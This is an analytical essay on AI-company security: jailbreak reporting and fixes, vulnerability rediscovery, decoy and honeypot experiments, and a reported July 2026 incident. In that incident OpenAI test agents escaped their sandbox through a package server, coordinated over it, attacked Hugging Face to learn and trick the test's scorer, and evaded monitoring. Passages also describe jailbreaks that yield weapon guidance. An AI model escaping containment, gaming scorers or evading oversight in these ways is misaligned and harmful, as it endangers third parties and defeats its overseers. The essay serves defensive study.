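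These restrictions also don't apply to every AI report. Longpre and colleagues surveyed reporting forms and found that the main security channels at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all allow some public disclosure. Anthropic also accepts reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks from anyone. It began doing so after an alleged jailbreak of this kind in its Claude Fable 5 model reportedly led the US government to suspend access within days of launch. The programme doesn't pay, but it requires no confidentiality agreement, and researchers may tell other companies and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave take this as evidence that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, determines how open a company is.

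They also complain that developers grade the reports themselves, often against criteria that the researcher can't see. A company that has advertised its safeguards has a reason to call a successful jailbreak minor. Gleave's organisation has good contacts at the large developers, but he finds that they still dispute severity, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

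It is hard to know how often companies grade reports unfairly. They don't always understate the severity, since OpenAI raised the severity of the shared-link flaw in ChatGPT after reproducing it. But any security specialist could check that flaw's effect. With a biological jailbreak, outsiders can't see the questions or the answers, so they have to rely on the company's account of how serious it was.

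In the article's most worrying case, Barton-Cooper himself emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI's address for reporting problems with its models in October 2025. He included redacted screenshots of step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. xAI may have fixed the flaw without telling him, but someone who reports a flaw and hears nothing can't tell whether to wait, warn somebody else or give up. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that silence may also suit a company's lawyers, since a written record of a known danger could help somebody who later sues for negligence, though they have no direct evidence that this happened at xAI.

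Google doesn't want a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, arguing that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that users can mark an answer as unsafe, but can't describe how they produced it and get no acknowledgement. They also dispute Google's argument, because some techniques let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

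Google's argument would justify excluding jailbreaks from a scheme that promises quick repairs. It is a weaker reason for not accepting reports of them at all, since long-term research also needs examples. Whether the fixes work depends on how a flaw in a model differs from a bug in a program.

### Why a flaw in a model is harder to fix

When an engineer fixes an ordinary software bug, the attack that used it usually stops working entirely, and anyone can run the attack again to check. Flaws in models are harder to fix completely, and the fixes are harder to check.

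Reproducing a reported flaw can be difficult, partly because the same prompt can produce different answers. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the exact model and version, whether the person used the website or a product built on the model, which mode was on, and the person's location. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. An engineer who tests the prompt on a slightly different version may see a refusal and close the report.

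A developer can respond to a reported jailbreak by training the model on examples of the attack or adding a classifier to detect similar requests, but either fix may only make the attack succeed less often. Suppose that a jailbreak works half the time and a fix cuts this to 5%. That is a 90% reduction, but an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts still has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). The fix is much more useful if the company also notices the failed attempts and closes the account, so monitoring matters more here than for an ordinary bug.

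Finally, a jailbreak may transfer to models made by other companies, so one developer's repair leaves the rest exposed. If the first developer announces what it has fixed, attackers learn what to try elsewhere. Conventional software has the same problem when several products share a library, but the library's maintainers can release one repaired version for everybody, which isn't possible for models that different companies have trained separately.

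Reports can still be useful. The best evidence of progress comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for several leading developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described how long his AISI team took to find universal jailbreaks in two models released six months apart. The first took about ten minutes, using an already public attack, and the second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. During this period, AISI reported attacks to OpenAI and Anthropic and worked with both on fixes.

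The improvement was uneven. On the same model, Davies's team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The latest models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the gains mainly to deliberate investment, such as classifiers built for particular dangers, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break. This supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave against Google, since it suggests companies can strengthen the safeguards they choose to work on.

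However, AISI had broken every model it tried. Seven hours is also very little time for a persistent attacker. Even the weakest attacker on RAND's scale has days, though few hobbyists have the skills of Davies's team. Davies calls time a rough measure and expects attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods as defences improve.

His figures date from 2025, but the problem persists in newer models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI flagship model of 2026, to help with cyberattacks. They also cite research by one of them that combined simple, public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. When a model has that many, blocking the one reported achieves little unless the fix also blocks similar ones.

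Real attackers do use jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Russian cybercriminals have used them, and the terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack planning. Reports about jailbreaks could therefore reduce misuse of a model, but they would do much less to prevent its theft, which depends on conventional flaws, or on stolen passwords and insiders that no report would cover.

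### How often two people find the same flaw

The sceptics' main claim about conventional flaws is that outsiders and states find different ones. The rediscovery rate is the closest measure of this, and its two best-known estimates, both from 2017, differ by a factor of about two.

The lower estimate comes from another RAND report, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), which used the records of a private group that had collected more than 200 zero-day exploits (working attacks on secret flaws) between 2002 and 2016. The report estimates that other people find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years, although about a quarter lasted less than 18 months. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the risk of losing an exploit in the first 90 days below 1%, but notes that the dataset is small and possibly unusual.

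Not everybody in the trade agreed with these numbers. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, an executive at the zero-day supplier Exodus, who put a zero-day's average life closer to one year and the maximum at three. That is one person's impression, but Brown has a large stake in knowing.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher figure for reported flaws. Of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, 12.7% had been reported to the vendor by at least two independent sources before becoming public. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it was only two of 57 flaws.

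These are corrected figures. The first version of the paper gave a range of 15% to 20%, which newspapers repeated. Herr and Schneier (2017) explained in *What You See Is What You Get* that they had relied on Chrome's own labels for duplicate reports. Many of those duplicates came from Google's automatic testing software, and others came from one person reporting the same flaw twice. Herr and Schneier also withdrew a claim about how much of the NSA's stock of secret flaws others would find, because nobody outside the agency knows which flaws it holds.

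A larger study of Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based, helps to explain the gap between the two estimates. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues, 2021) analysed 21,422 security reports filed between 2008 and early 2021. About 10% of the flaws had been rediscovered, close to the rate Herr and colleagues found for Chrome. The chance of rediscovery was highest just after the first report and then fell quickly. A fitted curve puts it at about 2% on the first day, 0.2% on the tenth and less than 0.02% on the hundredth, if Google has not yet released a fix.

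Adding up that curve over a year gives roughly an 11% chance of rediscovery, about two-thirds of it in the first month. A flaw that had gone a month without being rediscovered would have about a 4% chance of being rediscovered in the next eleven months. These estimates extend the curve well beyond the 100 days of data behind it, but the 4% is close to the 5.7% in the RAND report. Both estimates may therefore be right, because many flaws are easy to find and several people find them at once, while those that stay secret long enough to end up in a stockpile are mostly difficult to find.

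The case for bounties is weaker against states, because the flaws a state would keep secret are the ones outsiders are least likely to find. But even at a low rediscovery rate, bounties eventually remove some of those flaws.

Sivagnanam and colleagues also searched the reports for phrases such as "exploited in the wild" and identified 170 flaws that attackers had used, less than 1% of the total. Outsiders had also reported 92 of these, but the study doesn't show that they found the flaws independently or before the attacks. Some may have reported a flaw because they had seen somebody exploiting it.

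The exploited flaws were about as severe as the others, but they more often involved mistakes in how the browser manages memory and other resources. They were also more often in Blink, the component that turns a web page's code into what the user sees. The researchers recommend paying bounty hunters more to look for these types, but only 31 of the 170 had a recorded type, so the recommendation rests on little data. The comparison is also biased, because a flaw never joins the exploited group if an outsider reports it and Google fixes it before any attacker finds it. If a bounty worked perfectly for one type of flaw, attackers would use only the other types.

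The Chromium data are more encouraging about fixes. Half of the flaws were fixed within eight days of the first report, and half of the fixes reached users within 55 days. An attacker who already knows the flaw therefore has several more weeks to use it between the fix and its release. A hosted service such as ChatGPT largely avoids this delay.

### An attacker with three secret flaws

Rediscovery can be fairly common without disarming a well-supplied attacker. Suppose that each secret flaw has a 20% chance of being found and fixed within a year, which is near the top of the range that Herr and colleagues measured. An attacker holds three such flaws and needs only one to get in. If the flaws are independent, the chance of losing all three in a year is

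0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or 0.8%. The attacker therefore still has a way in 99.2% of the time, even before finding or buying any replacements.

If the attacker instead needs all three flaws together, losing any one of them breaks the attack, and the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Attackers often combine weaknesses this way, for example using one to run code in a browser and another to escape from the browser into the rest of the computer.

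| Chance of losing each flaw in a year | Loses all three in one year | Loses all three in five years | Loses at least one in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.02% | 1.6% | 16% |
| 12.7% | 0.2% | 12% | 33% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 91% | 88% |

The first two rows use the rediscovery rates from Ablon and Bogart and from Herr and colleagues, although the second is only roughly a yearly figure. The chance of a fix is lower than the chance of rediscovery, because somebody who rediscovers a flaw doesn't always report it. A second spy agency, for example, would leave it open.

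On the other hand, the flaws may not be independent. An engineer who receives a report about one part of a program often checks the surrounding code and finds similar mistakes. If the attacker's three flaws were so alike that fixing one always led to fixing the others, the chance of losing all three would be 20% instead of 0.8%. A company can make such linked fixes more likely by searching for related flaws after each report.

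The example supports a limited version of the sceptics' claim. In any given year, a bounty is unlikely to shut out an attacker who has spare flaws. But it can interrupt attacks that need several flaws at once, and it makes a stockpile more expensive to maintain.

### What AI bug-finders change

All of these rediscovery estimates use data from February 2021 or earlier, before AI systems became good at finding vulnerabilities. There are good reasons to expect higher rates in 2026, but no comparable measurement shows how much higher.

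Automatic tools already produced about a third of the Chromium reports, mostly by feeding programs random data until something crashed. Herr and colleagues point out that a tool anyone can use makes rediscovery more likely, because attackers can run it too. A capable AI model is such a tool, and it can look for far more kinds of mistake. If bounty hunters, companies and spies all use similar models to search the same code, they should find many of the same flaws.

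This could help defenders by raising the chance that the attacker loses each flaw. In the example, a rise from 20% to 50% would increase the yearly chance of losing all three from 0.8% to 12.5%. The losses would also be less independent, since one new model might find all three flaws in the same week. But attackers would also find new flaws faster, and the change would benefit whoever searched first. A company has the advantage that it can run the model on source code outsiders can't see.

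Finding more flaws doesn't help if nobody has time to check the reports. cURL, a data-transfer tool built into a huge range of software, stopped paying for vulnerability reports after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its small team. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewarded people for finding flaws in widely used open-source software, has also halted.

A rise in discoveries can lead to fewer fixes. For example, a team that can check 100 reports a month might receive exactly 100, of which 20 are valid, and find all 20. If AI tools then raise the monthly total to 400 reports, of which 40 are valid, and the team still checks 100 at random, it will find only about ten of the valid ones. Any attacker using the same tools can exploit the other 30 or so.

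Some of the extra reports will be duplicates, because honest researchers who find the same bug will each report it to the company. A higher rediscovery rate therefore accounts for part of the longer queue. Large AI companies are better placed than cURL to handle the extra reports, since they can pay for more reviewers and use their own models to sort reports. Piao and colleagues found that two companies had already added rules on AI-assisted reports, such as a requirement to disclose the use of AI.

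### Proposed remedies

FLARE-AI, a reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, lets people fill in one form instead of finding and completing several. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system directs the reporter elsewhere, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, it asks further questions that fit the case, only six of which require an answer. It then produces a machine-readable report, which the reporter can keep or send to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases, including CERT/CC. FLARE-AI doesn't store the report, so it doesn't create a central collection of unfixed flaws that somebody could steal.

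This would have helped a researcher with a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models, though it wouldn't have made xAI reply. Security researchers tried early versions by filing real flaws they had found, and their comments led to changes in the form. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether the system increases reporting, speeds up triage or improves coordination. The system might make overload worse, since sending a poor report to 20 companies would be as easy as sending it to one. But the structured format should make duplicates easier to recognise, so the net effect on overload is unclear.

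The Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework is a common scale for grading jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who welcome it, Anthropic published it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after the government's intervention over Fable 5. The scale makes it harder for two companies to rate the same jailbreak very differently without explanation. But it covers only cybersecurity, and a company with a reason to understate a problem can still misapply it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert, and companies to publish how often their managers overrule such an expert.

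For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks, modelled on CERT/CC. It would receive reports all year, grade them, alert every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, and set a limited period of secrecy. Participating companies would fund the rewards. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks people report for each model, how severe they are and how long the fixes take.

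Those figures would answer much of the dispute about fixes if somebody also tested the fixes. A tester could return to each reported jailbreak a month later, try it and a set of close variations many times, and publish the success rates before and after the fix. Google would be right that individual reports achieve little if most variations still worked, but its reason for excluding jailbreaks would look much weaker if a few examples were enough to block them all.

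Only the victims of attacks have the information needed to settle whether outsiders find the flaws that attackers use. Whenever a company discovers that an intruder has exploited a flaw, it could check whether anyone had reported the flaw before the attack, and record whether anyone reports it independently before the details become public. This would take many cases, because even if none of 30 exploited flaws matched an outside report, outsiders could still be finding almost 10% of the flaws that attackers use. No single AI company is likely to have 30 well-documented cases, so companies would have to pool theirs.

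## Whether skilled attackers touch decoys

The sceptics also claim that skilled intruders will recognise or avoid decoys. This is easier to test than the claim about flaws, because researchers can put decoys on a network, hire people to attack it and watch what they do. Much of the best evidence comes from Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, an NSA researcher, and her colleagues. She advocates decoys, but one result from her experiments strongly favours the sceptics.

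### One red team, four attempts

*Friend or Faux* (Ferguson-Walter, LaFon and Shade, 2017) reports the first experiment, which followed a single team of three professional attackers. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes it in more detail. The team attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart. They were asked to map the network and steal anything interesting, and they explained their thinking aloud as they worked. The researchers changed what the team knew each time.

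| Attempt | Decoys on the network | What the team knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Nothing about decoys | Aimed 83% of its exploits at decoys, which were 19% of the machines |
| 2 | Yes | That there were decoys | Grew more cautious and changed targets, but still couldn't tell which machines were fake |
| 3 | No | That there were decoys, which was false | Spent a long time looking for them and confidently labelled real machines as fake |
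| 4 | Yes | The decoy system's user guide and marketing material | Avoided detection, but had to use slower and older methods |

If the team had chosen its targets at random in the first attempt, only about 19% of its exploits would have gone to decoys. Instead, it attacked the machines that looked weakest, which ran Windows XP. The 83% figure counts exploits rather than machines, so repeated attempts on one decoy would raise it. When an exploit failed, the team tended to blame its own typing or an unreliable tool and didn't suspect the machine.

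Only the fourth attempt supports the sceptics. The team still found the decoys harder to identify than it had expected, but it had learned what triggered an alarm and avoided sending any packets (units of network traffic) that might trigger one. A persistent attacker could plausibly get the same documents by buying the product or reading the victim's internal pages.

Ferguson-Walter counts this as a partial success for the defender, because a slower attacker gives the security team more time to find him. The extra time helps only if a decoy or another tool alerts the team. Without an alarm, the defenders don't know there is anyone to look for, and the delay only postpones the theft.

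The experiment also had only three participants and no comparison group. The team had encountered these decoys twice before the fourth attempt, so some of its success may have come from experience rather than the documents.

### The Tularosa study

*The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes a larger experiment designed to fix these weaknesses. The researchers recruited more than 130 professional red teamers, who each worked alone against an identical copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. For some participants, they added 50 decoys that answered scans almost exactly as real machines would, but every attack on the decoys failed. They also warned some of the participants with decoys, and some of those without, that "there may be deception on the network", which produced four groups.

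*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the first day's results for 123 of its 139 participants. Figures in the table are averages unless marked otherwise. The participants' favourite exploit was EternalBlue, which attacks Windows.

| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
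|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| EternalBlue attacks detected on real machines | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Successful exploits, by participants' own account | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Number of people who stole valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Minutes before the first decoy alarm | – | – | 20.6 | 11.7 |
| Decoys singled out for attack | – | – | 1.7 | 3.4 |
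| Number of people who tried to log in to a decoy | – | – | 22 | 11 |

Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine, but alarms were easy to set off. A single packet sent to a decoy counted as an alarm, and half of the machines were decoys. Anyone who scanned the network to see what was there would therefore set off many alarms at once, and the average participant set off more than 10,000.

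The logins are better evidence that the decoys fooled people, since nobody has much reason to log in to a machine they believe is fake. Of the 30 participants who were given no warning, 22 tried to log in to a decoy. Of all the commands that named a machine's address, 52% named a decoy, about what we would expect if participants couldn't tell decoys from real machines. The decoys were convincing but don't seem to have been especially attractive. Those in the case study drew far more than their share of the attacks, so how weak a decoy looks may matter a good deal.

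Decoys also slowed people down. Participants who faced them sent about 25% less data to real machines and had fewer successful attacks, partly because they had 100 machines to search in a day instead of 50. Ferguson-Walter reasonably replies that adding targets is how decoys work, but an attacker with several months has time to search more machines.

The paper tests many measures and leaves out most of the comparisons that weren't statistically significant, so the published results probably look more consistent than the full set would. The difference in stolen files narrowly missed significance. The row on successful exploits is approximate, because the paper's combined average for the two decoy groups (1.4) is lower than the average for either group.

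### The Moonraker study

*The Moonraker Study*, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, tested a different kind of deception, in which software on the machines themselves gave false answers to the attacker's commands. The participants were 59 employees of one technology company who thought they were evaluating a training course. They watched a 90-minute video on attack methods, then had two and a half hours to steal a list of the programs running on another machine.

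For 29 of the 59 participants, two of the four machines they could attack were decoys. The other two were real but sometimes behaved deceptively, for example by running a program five minutes later than requested or corrupting a copied file. The remaining 30 participants met no deception, and 63% of them completed the task, significantly more than in the deceived group. Deceived participants who succeeded took 106 minutes on average, compared with 76 minutes without deception, even after the researchers subtracted the five-minute delay. Only 41% of the deceived participants suspected deception.

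This experiment provides much less evidence about skilled attackers, since 73% of the participants had never done red-team work. The set-up also favoured the defence, because the decoys were the first and last machines on the list, and 97% of participants started at one of those two positions. The instructions also limited participants to commands that the software could falsify. Shade and colleagues conclude that future experiments need people with experience of breaking into networks. Their study measured how much the deception obstructed people, not whether it would have alerted anyone.

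### One day compared with several months

Most of the limits on these results come from the experimental conditions. The Tularosa participants had one day for each attack, although more than half said a typical job lasted at least a week. Ferguson-Walter thinks the time limit probably made many of them more aggressive and less careful.

A longer stay could help either side. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance of touching a decoy on each day that he explores the network. Over 200 days, his chance of touching at least one is 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A long stay is dangerous for an intruder who keeps exploring, but much safer for one who has found what he wants and returns only to that machine, or who knows what sets off the alarm. An intruder who stays for months can also spend the first few weeks reading the victim's documents and watching which machines employees really use, which nobody could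 do in a day on a simulated network.

The researchers planned to study how the effects last. They gave each participant a second day on a similar network with different conditions to see, for example, whether someone who had met decoys on the first day would behave differently without them on the second. They had not finished analysing the second day when Ferguson-Walter wrote her review in 2022. Those results would cover only two days, far short of the 122 days that Mandiant gives as the median for espionage.

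There were also no live defenders in the Tularosa study, so nobody responded when a participant set off an alarm. Participants who had received the warning and faced decoys set off an alarm within 12 minutes on average. Those who had received the warning, with or without decoys, took nearly three hours to single out a real machine for attack. A security team that responded promptly would have had more than two hours to act, but the study could not measure how often a team would ignore the alarm and gain nothing from it.

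Live defenders would have changed the attackers' behaviour too. If defenders evict a persistent attacker minutes after he touches a particular server, he has a good idea which one to avoid next time. A company can reduce this problem by watching him for a while before evicting him, or by moving its decoys afterwards.

Finally, the instructions asked participants to imagine they were a persistent attacker and to avoid spoiling future operations, but setting off alarms did not reduce their pay. A real intelligence service could lose access that took it a year to obtain, along with any secret flaw it had used. It should therefore be more careful than the participants, so the 100% alarm rate is best read as an upper limit. The participants were also not specialists in this kind of work. Asked how closely imitating a persistent adversary matched their usual jobs, they gave an average rating of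 2.6 on a scale of 1 to 5.

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues point out that the study may understate the value of decoys because its decoys were as simple as possible, and many commercial products offer more convincing ones.

### Should a company admit that it has decoys?

Many security specialists believe decoys work only if attackers don't know about them. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues cite a survey of the field that took this view. They also cite an older theory that predicts the opposite, because someone who expects traps will start to see them in harmless things.

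Most of the Tularosa results support the older theory. Among people who faced decoys, those who had received the warning singled out twice as many decoys for attack and misjudged 45% more machines, for example by mistaking a real one for a decoy. They also made fewer EternalBlue attacks on real machines than any other group. Only one expert in the study correctly identified any decoys. That expert had received the warning, also mistook several real machines for decoys, and reported that the warning "really screwed with my head".

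The login figures are harder to fit into this account. Only 11 people in the warned group tried to log in to a decoy, half as many as in the other group. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the warned group had made less progress, since its members continued to set off minor alarms all day. But the warning could also have made people more careful just before a risky step, which could be a disadvantage for a company that investigates only the more serious alarms.

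A company might get the same benefit by announcing decoys that it doesn't have. In the case study, the red team lost a lot of time because of the false warning. In the Tularosa study, a warning without decoys made no statistically significant difference, although one participant blamed a wasted day on deception that wasn't there. The researchers suspect that their simulated network was too tidy. Real networks are full of old and badly configured machines that a suspicious attacker could mistake for traps. This explanation is plausible, but so far the evidence that a bluff works comes from one team of three people.

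The experiments suggest that a company can safely say it uses decoys as long as it hides the details. In the Tularosa study, a single vague sentence of warning mostly made the attackers perform worse. In the case study, the user guide told the team what set off the alarms, and the team stopped setting them off. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also expect decoys to work less well if an attacker knows which product the company uses and where.

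Persistent attackers are good at finding details that reveal a decoy. Someone who has been reading an administrator's email for three months may find the purchase order for the decoy system, and an announcement that the company uses decoys gives him a reason to search for it. An insider may have helped to install it. A company that wants its decoys to work against these attackers has to limit who knows about them, as it would for research secrets, and probably shouldn't rely on a product's standard settings.

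### Recognition by software and by LLM agents

Attackers can also use software to look for decoys. Bridges and colleagues describe a project in which Morishita and colleagues used 20 automatic checks to find more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet. Bridges and colleagues also cite Cabral and colleagues, who showed that owners can make a popular honeypot considerably harder to detect by changing its configuration.

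The view that a skilled attacker soon recognises a simple honeypot seems to contradict the Tularosa study, in which simple decoys fooled nearly everybody. One explanation is that the public honeypots in Morishita's survey were copies of well-known programs, which anyone can download and study, while the Tularosa participants had one day on an unfamiliar network and many innocent explanations for a failed attack. It is unclear which situation is closer to that of a state attacker inside an AI company, who has time but may never have seen that company's decoys before.

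AI agents could bring this sort of expertise to attackers who lack it. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, tested an attack agent with and without specific clues for recognising honeypots. Pasquini and colleagues report that the agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases with the clues, compared with 19% without them. The clues came from published research, so other attackers could give their agents similar help.

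This very large difference suggests that experiments with unprepared agents may be a poor guide to how prepared ones behave. However, the 97% applies to open-source honeypots, the kind researchers have studied most. It doesn't show how well the agent would do against decoys a company had built for itself.

An agent that recognises 97% of decoys still has about a one in four chance of missing at least one if it comes across ten and judges each independently (1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%). Its mistakes may not be independent, however, because ten copies of the same decoy would probably all fool it or all fail to.

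Attackers may also recognise a decoy too late. When a visitor on the open internet spots a honeypot and leaves, the owner learns less about attack methods. Inside a company, an agent that connects to a decoy to check whether it is real has already triggered an alert. To avoid this, the agent has to judge the machine without contacting it, from documents or from traffic it can observe. Knowing how often attackers can do that would help a company more than the 97% figure, but none of these studies measured it.

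Being recognised does more harm to decoys meant to waste an attacker's time. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, point out that a fixed script may keep attacking a decoy it has selected, while an LLM agent can reconsider as evidence accumulates and spend its limited budget on another machine. Their own agents could skip machines they suspected of being honeypots.

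Agents also differ in how easily decoys fool them. In the experiment by Roh and colleagues, planted secrets fooled ARTEX but not Claude Opus 4.8. The *Rouxii* paper suggests that language models inherit human biases, which makes them easy to deceive by default. If so, the Tularosa results may apply to unprepared agents as well as people. But an operator can change an agent's instructions in minutes, whereas people need years to become good at spotting traps.

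An earlier attempt to put decoys inside a model was also vulnerable to attackers who knew how the trap worked. In 2020, Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago proposed training deliberate weak spots, called trapdoors, into a neural network, so that anyone searching for inputs to fool it would tend to find those first and be detected. Nicholas Carlini, who is known for breaking such defences, then partly broke this one with attacks that the basic version failed to detect. Shan and colleagues amended the defence in response. The case is now mainly of historical interest, since it concerned classifiers rather than today's language models.

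### Which attackers the evidence covers

The experiments give good evidence that most capable people will touch a decoy if they arrive on an unfamiliar network, have little time and don't know how its decoys work. Many criminals are probably in this position, and so is a spy in his first hours on a network if he has to scan it to find his way around.

There is much less evidence about attackers who have months to work, who have read about the decoys or who already know the network. The only evidence on attackers who had read about the decoys is the red team's fourth attempt, which escaped detection. None of these experiments tested an insider, or an intruder who stays in the routers and never explores the machines behind them. All the Tularosa participants worked for American companies, and Ferguson-Walter acknowledges that nobody knows how closely their behaviour resembles that of criminals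 or foreign state hackers. She and her colleagues expect some persistent attackers to learn to avoid decoys, but argue that decoys would still be worth having against everyone else.

According to Ferguson-Walter, companies that buy decoy products also have hardly any public evidence of how well particular products work, and no standard test for comparing them. She suggests that vendors see publishing such tests as a risk to sales, and that their customers don't ask for them.

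A better experiment would hire red teams for about six months each to attack realistic networks with a working security staff. Only some networks would have decoys. Among the teams facing decoys, some would know nothing about them, some would know only that they existed, and some would have the documentation. Each team would lose part of its pay whenever the defenders removed it from the network, which would give it a reason to avoid detection. The researchers would mainly measure how many teams reached their target before the defenders removed them, and would also record whether a decoy had raised the alarm.

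This experiment would be expensive. If decoys cut the share of teams that succeed from 60% to 30%, it would need about 42 teams with decoys and 42 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With three people in each team, that is 126 person-years of skilled work. Comparing teams by what they knew would require even more teams. Companies could spread the cost by using the red teams they already hire, deciding at random whether to switch their decoys on before each exercise, and pooling the results.

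Researchers could run many of the attacks more cheaply with AI agents. They could let several hundred agents work for weeks on copies of the same network, some with the documentation and some without, and use a few human teams to check that people behave similarly. If the agents and teams that had read the documentation still touched decoys before reaching their targets, that would greatly weaken the sceptics' case on this point. If they reached their targets undetected, as the red team did on its fourth attempt, a company would have good reason to rely on decoys only against attackers other than states, and to find another defence against states.

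## How intrusions at AI companies were discovered

Experiments with hired red teams show whether capable people touch decoys, but only real intrusions can show which defences detect an attack that nobody arranged. Few AI companies have described such an intrusion in detail. The main exception is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents carried it out, and Hugging Face, OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, have all published accounts.

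The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI meant them to work separately in an isolated environment, but let them fetch software packages through a server called Artifactory. Over several weeks, agents turned this server into a message board and a route to the internet. METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The two groups concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

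Nobody directed the attack, so it wasn't espionage. But the agents acted much as a persistent attacker would, finding another way out after OpenAI closed the first one. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack to be highly persistent.

| System | First access | First known signal | Recognised | Made public | Who noticed, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face user accounts | 13 May | None reported | After August | After August | An independent researcher, looking back at the agents' activity |
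| OpenAI's package server | 26 May; administrator control on 26 June | Late May | 5 July | August | OpenAI staff, after the server failed |
| OpenAI's stored software images | 9 July | None reported | After 19 July | August | OpenAI's investigators |
| Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | During the attack | About 13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face, by AI-assisted analysis of security signals |
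| OpenAI's research cluster | 19 July | 19 July | 19 July | August | OpenAI's monitoring tool, which flagged unusual use of credentials |

The third row describes a supply-chain attack inside an AI company. The agents replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's store with one they controlled, so that any machine requesting the original would run their code. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine had run it.

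### Hugging Face's weekend

According to OpenAI's technical report, at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July a Hugging Face production machine opened a file the agents had prepared and returned internal information, including credentials. By 16:07 the agents were running their own commands on a production machine.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted detection with finding the intrusion. The company uses a language model to separate real threats from daily noise in its security data, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. The post appeared on a Thursday and dates the discovery to "earlier this week", which probably means Monday 13 July. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's longer report by the IT firm noze, the agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC that Monday,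 after the security team had cut their network access. By then they had been inside for about 58 hours.

Hugging Face's security tools detected parts of the attack before anyone connected them. According to noze, several layers of security, including the system that collects security logs, produced alerts that weren't given enough priority. Most of the intrusion happened on a weekend, which may have made this worse. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this didn't always happen before.

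Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July, including their preparations elsewhere. According to extracts from the company's report that skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, most of these actions led nowhere, and the failures hid the path that worked. The agents sent their commands through ordinary public websites, which a filter looking for disreputable addresses would allow. They also encoded their data, so a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators could find after working out the encoding.

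Hugging Face did well by the usual measure, taking 58 hours against a median of 14 days across Mandiant's 2025 cases. But OpenAI calculates that the agents needed less than 13 hours to get from running code on one machine to administrator-level control across several groups of machines. A team that investigates every alarm by the next working day may still be too late to stop an attacker this fast.

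Hugging Face removed the intruder without knowing whose it was. In its post of 16 July, the company said it didn't know which model had powered the agents. Its investigators had first sent the attack records to commercial AI models, which refused to analyse them because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team instead analysed the records with GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines.

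### What OpenAI saw before the breach

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face's production systems.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did | Time before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The information did not prompt a wider response | About six weeks |
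| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged an agent probing the internal network | Staff investigated and let the test continue | 14 days |
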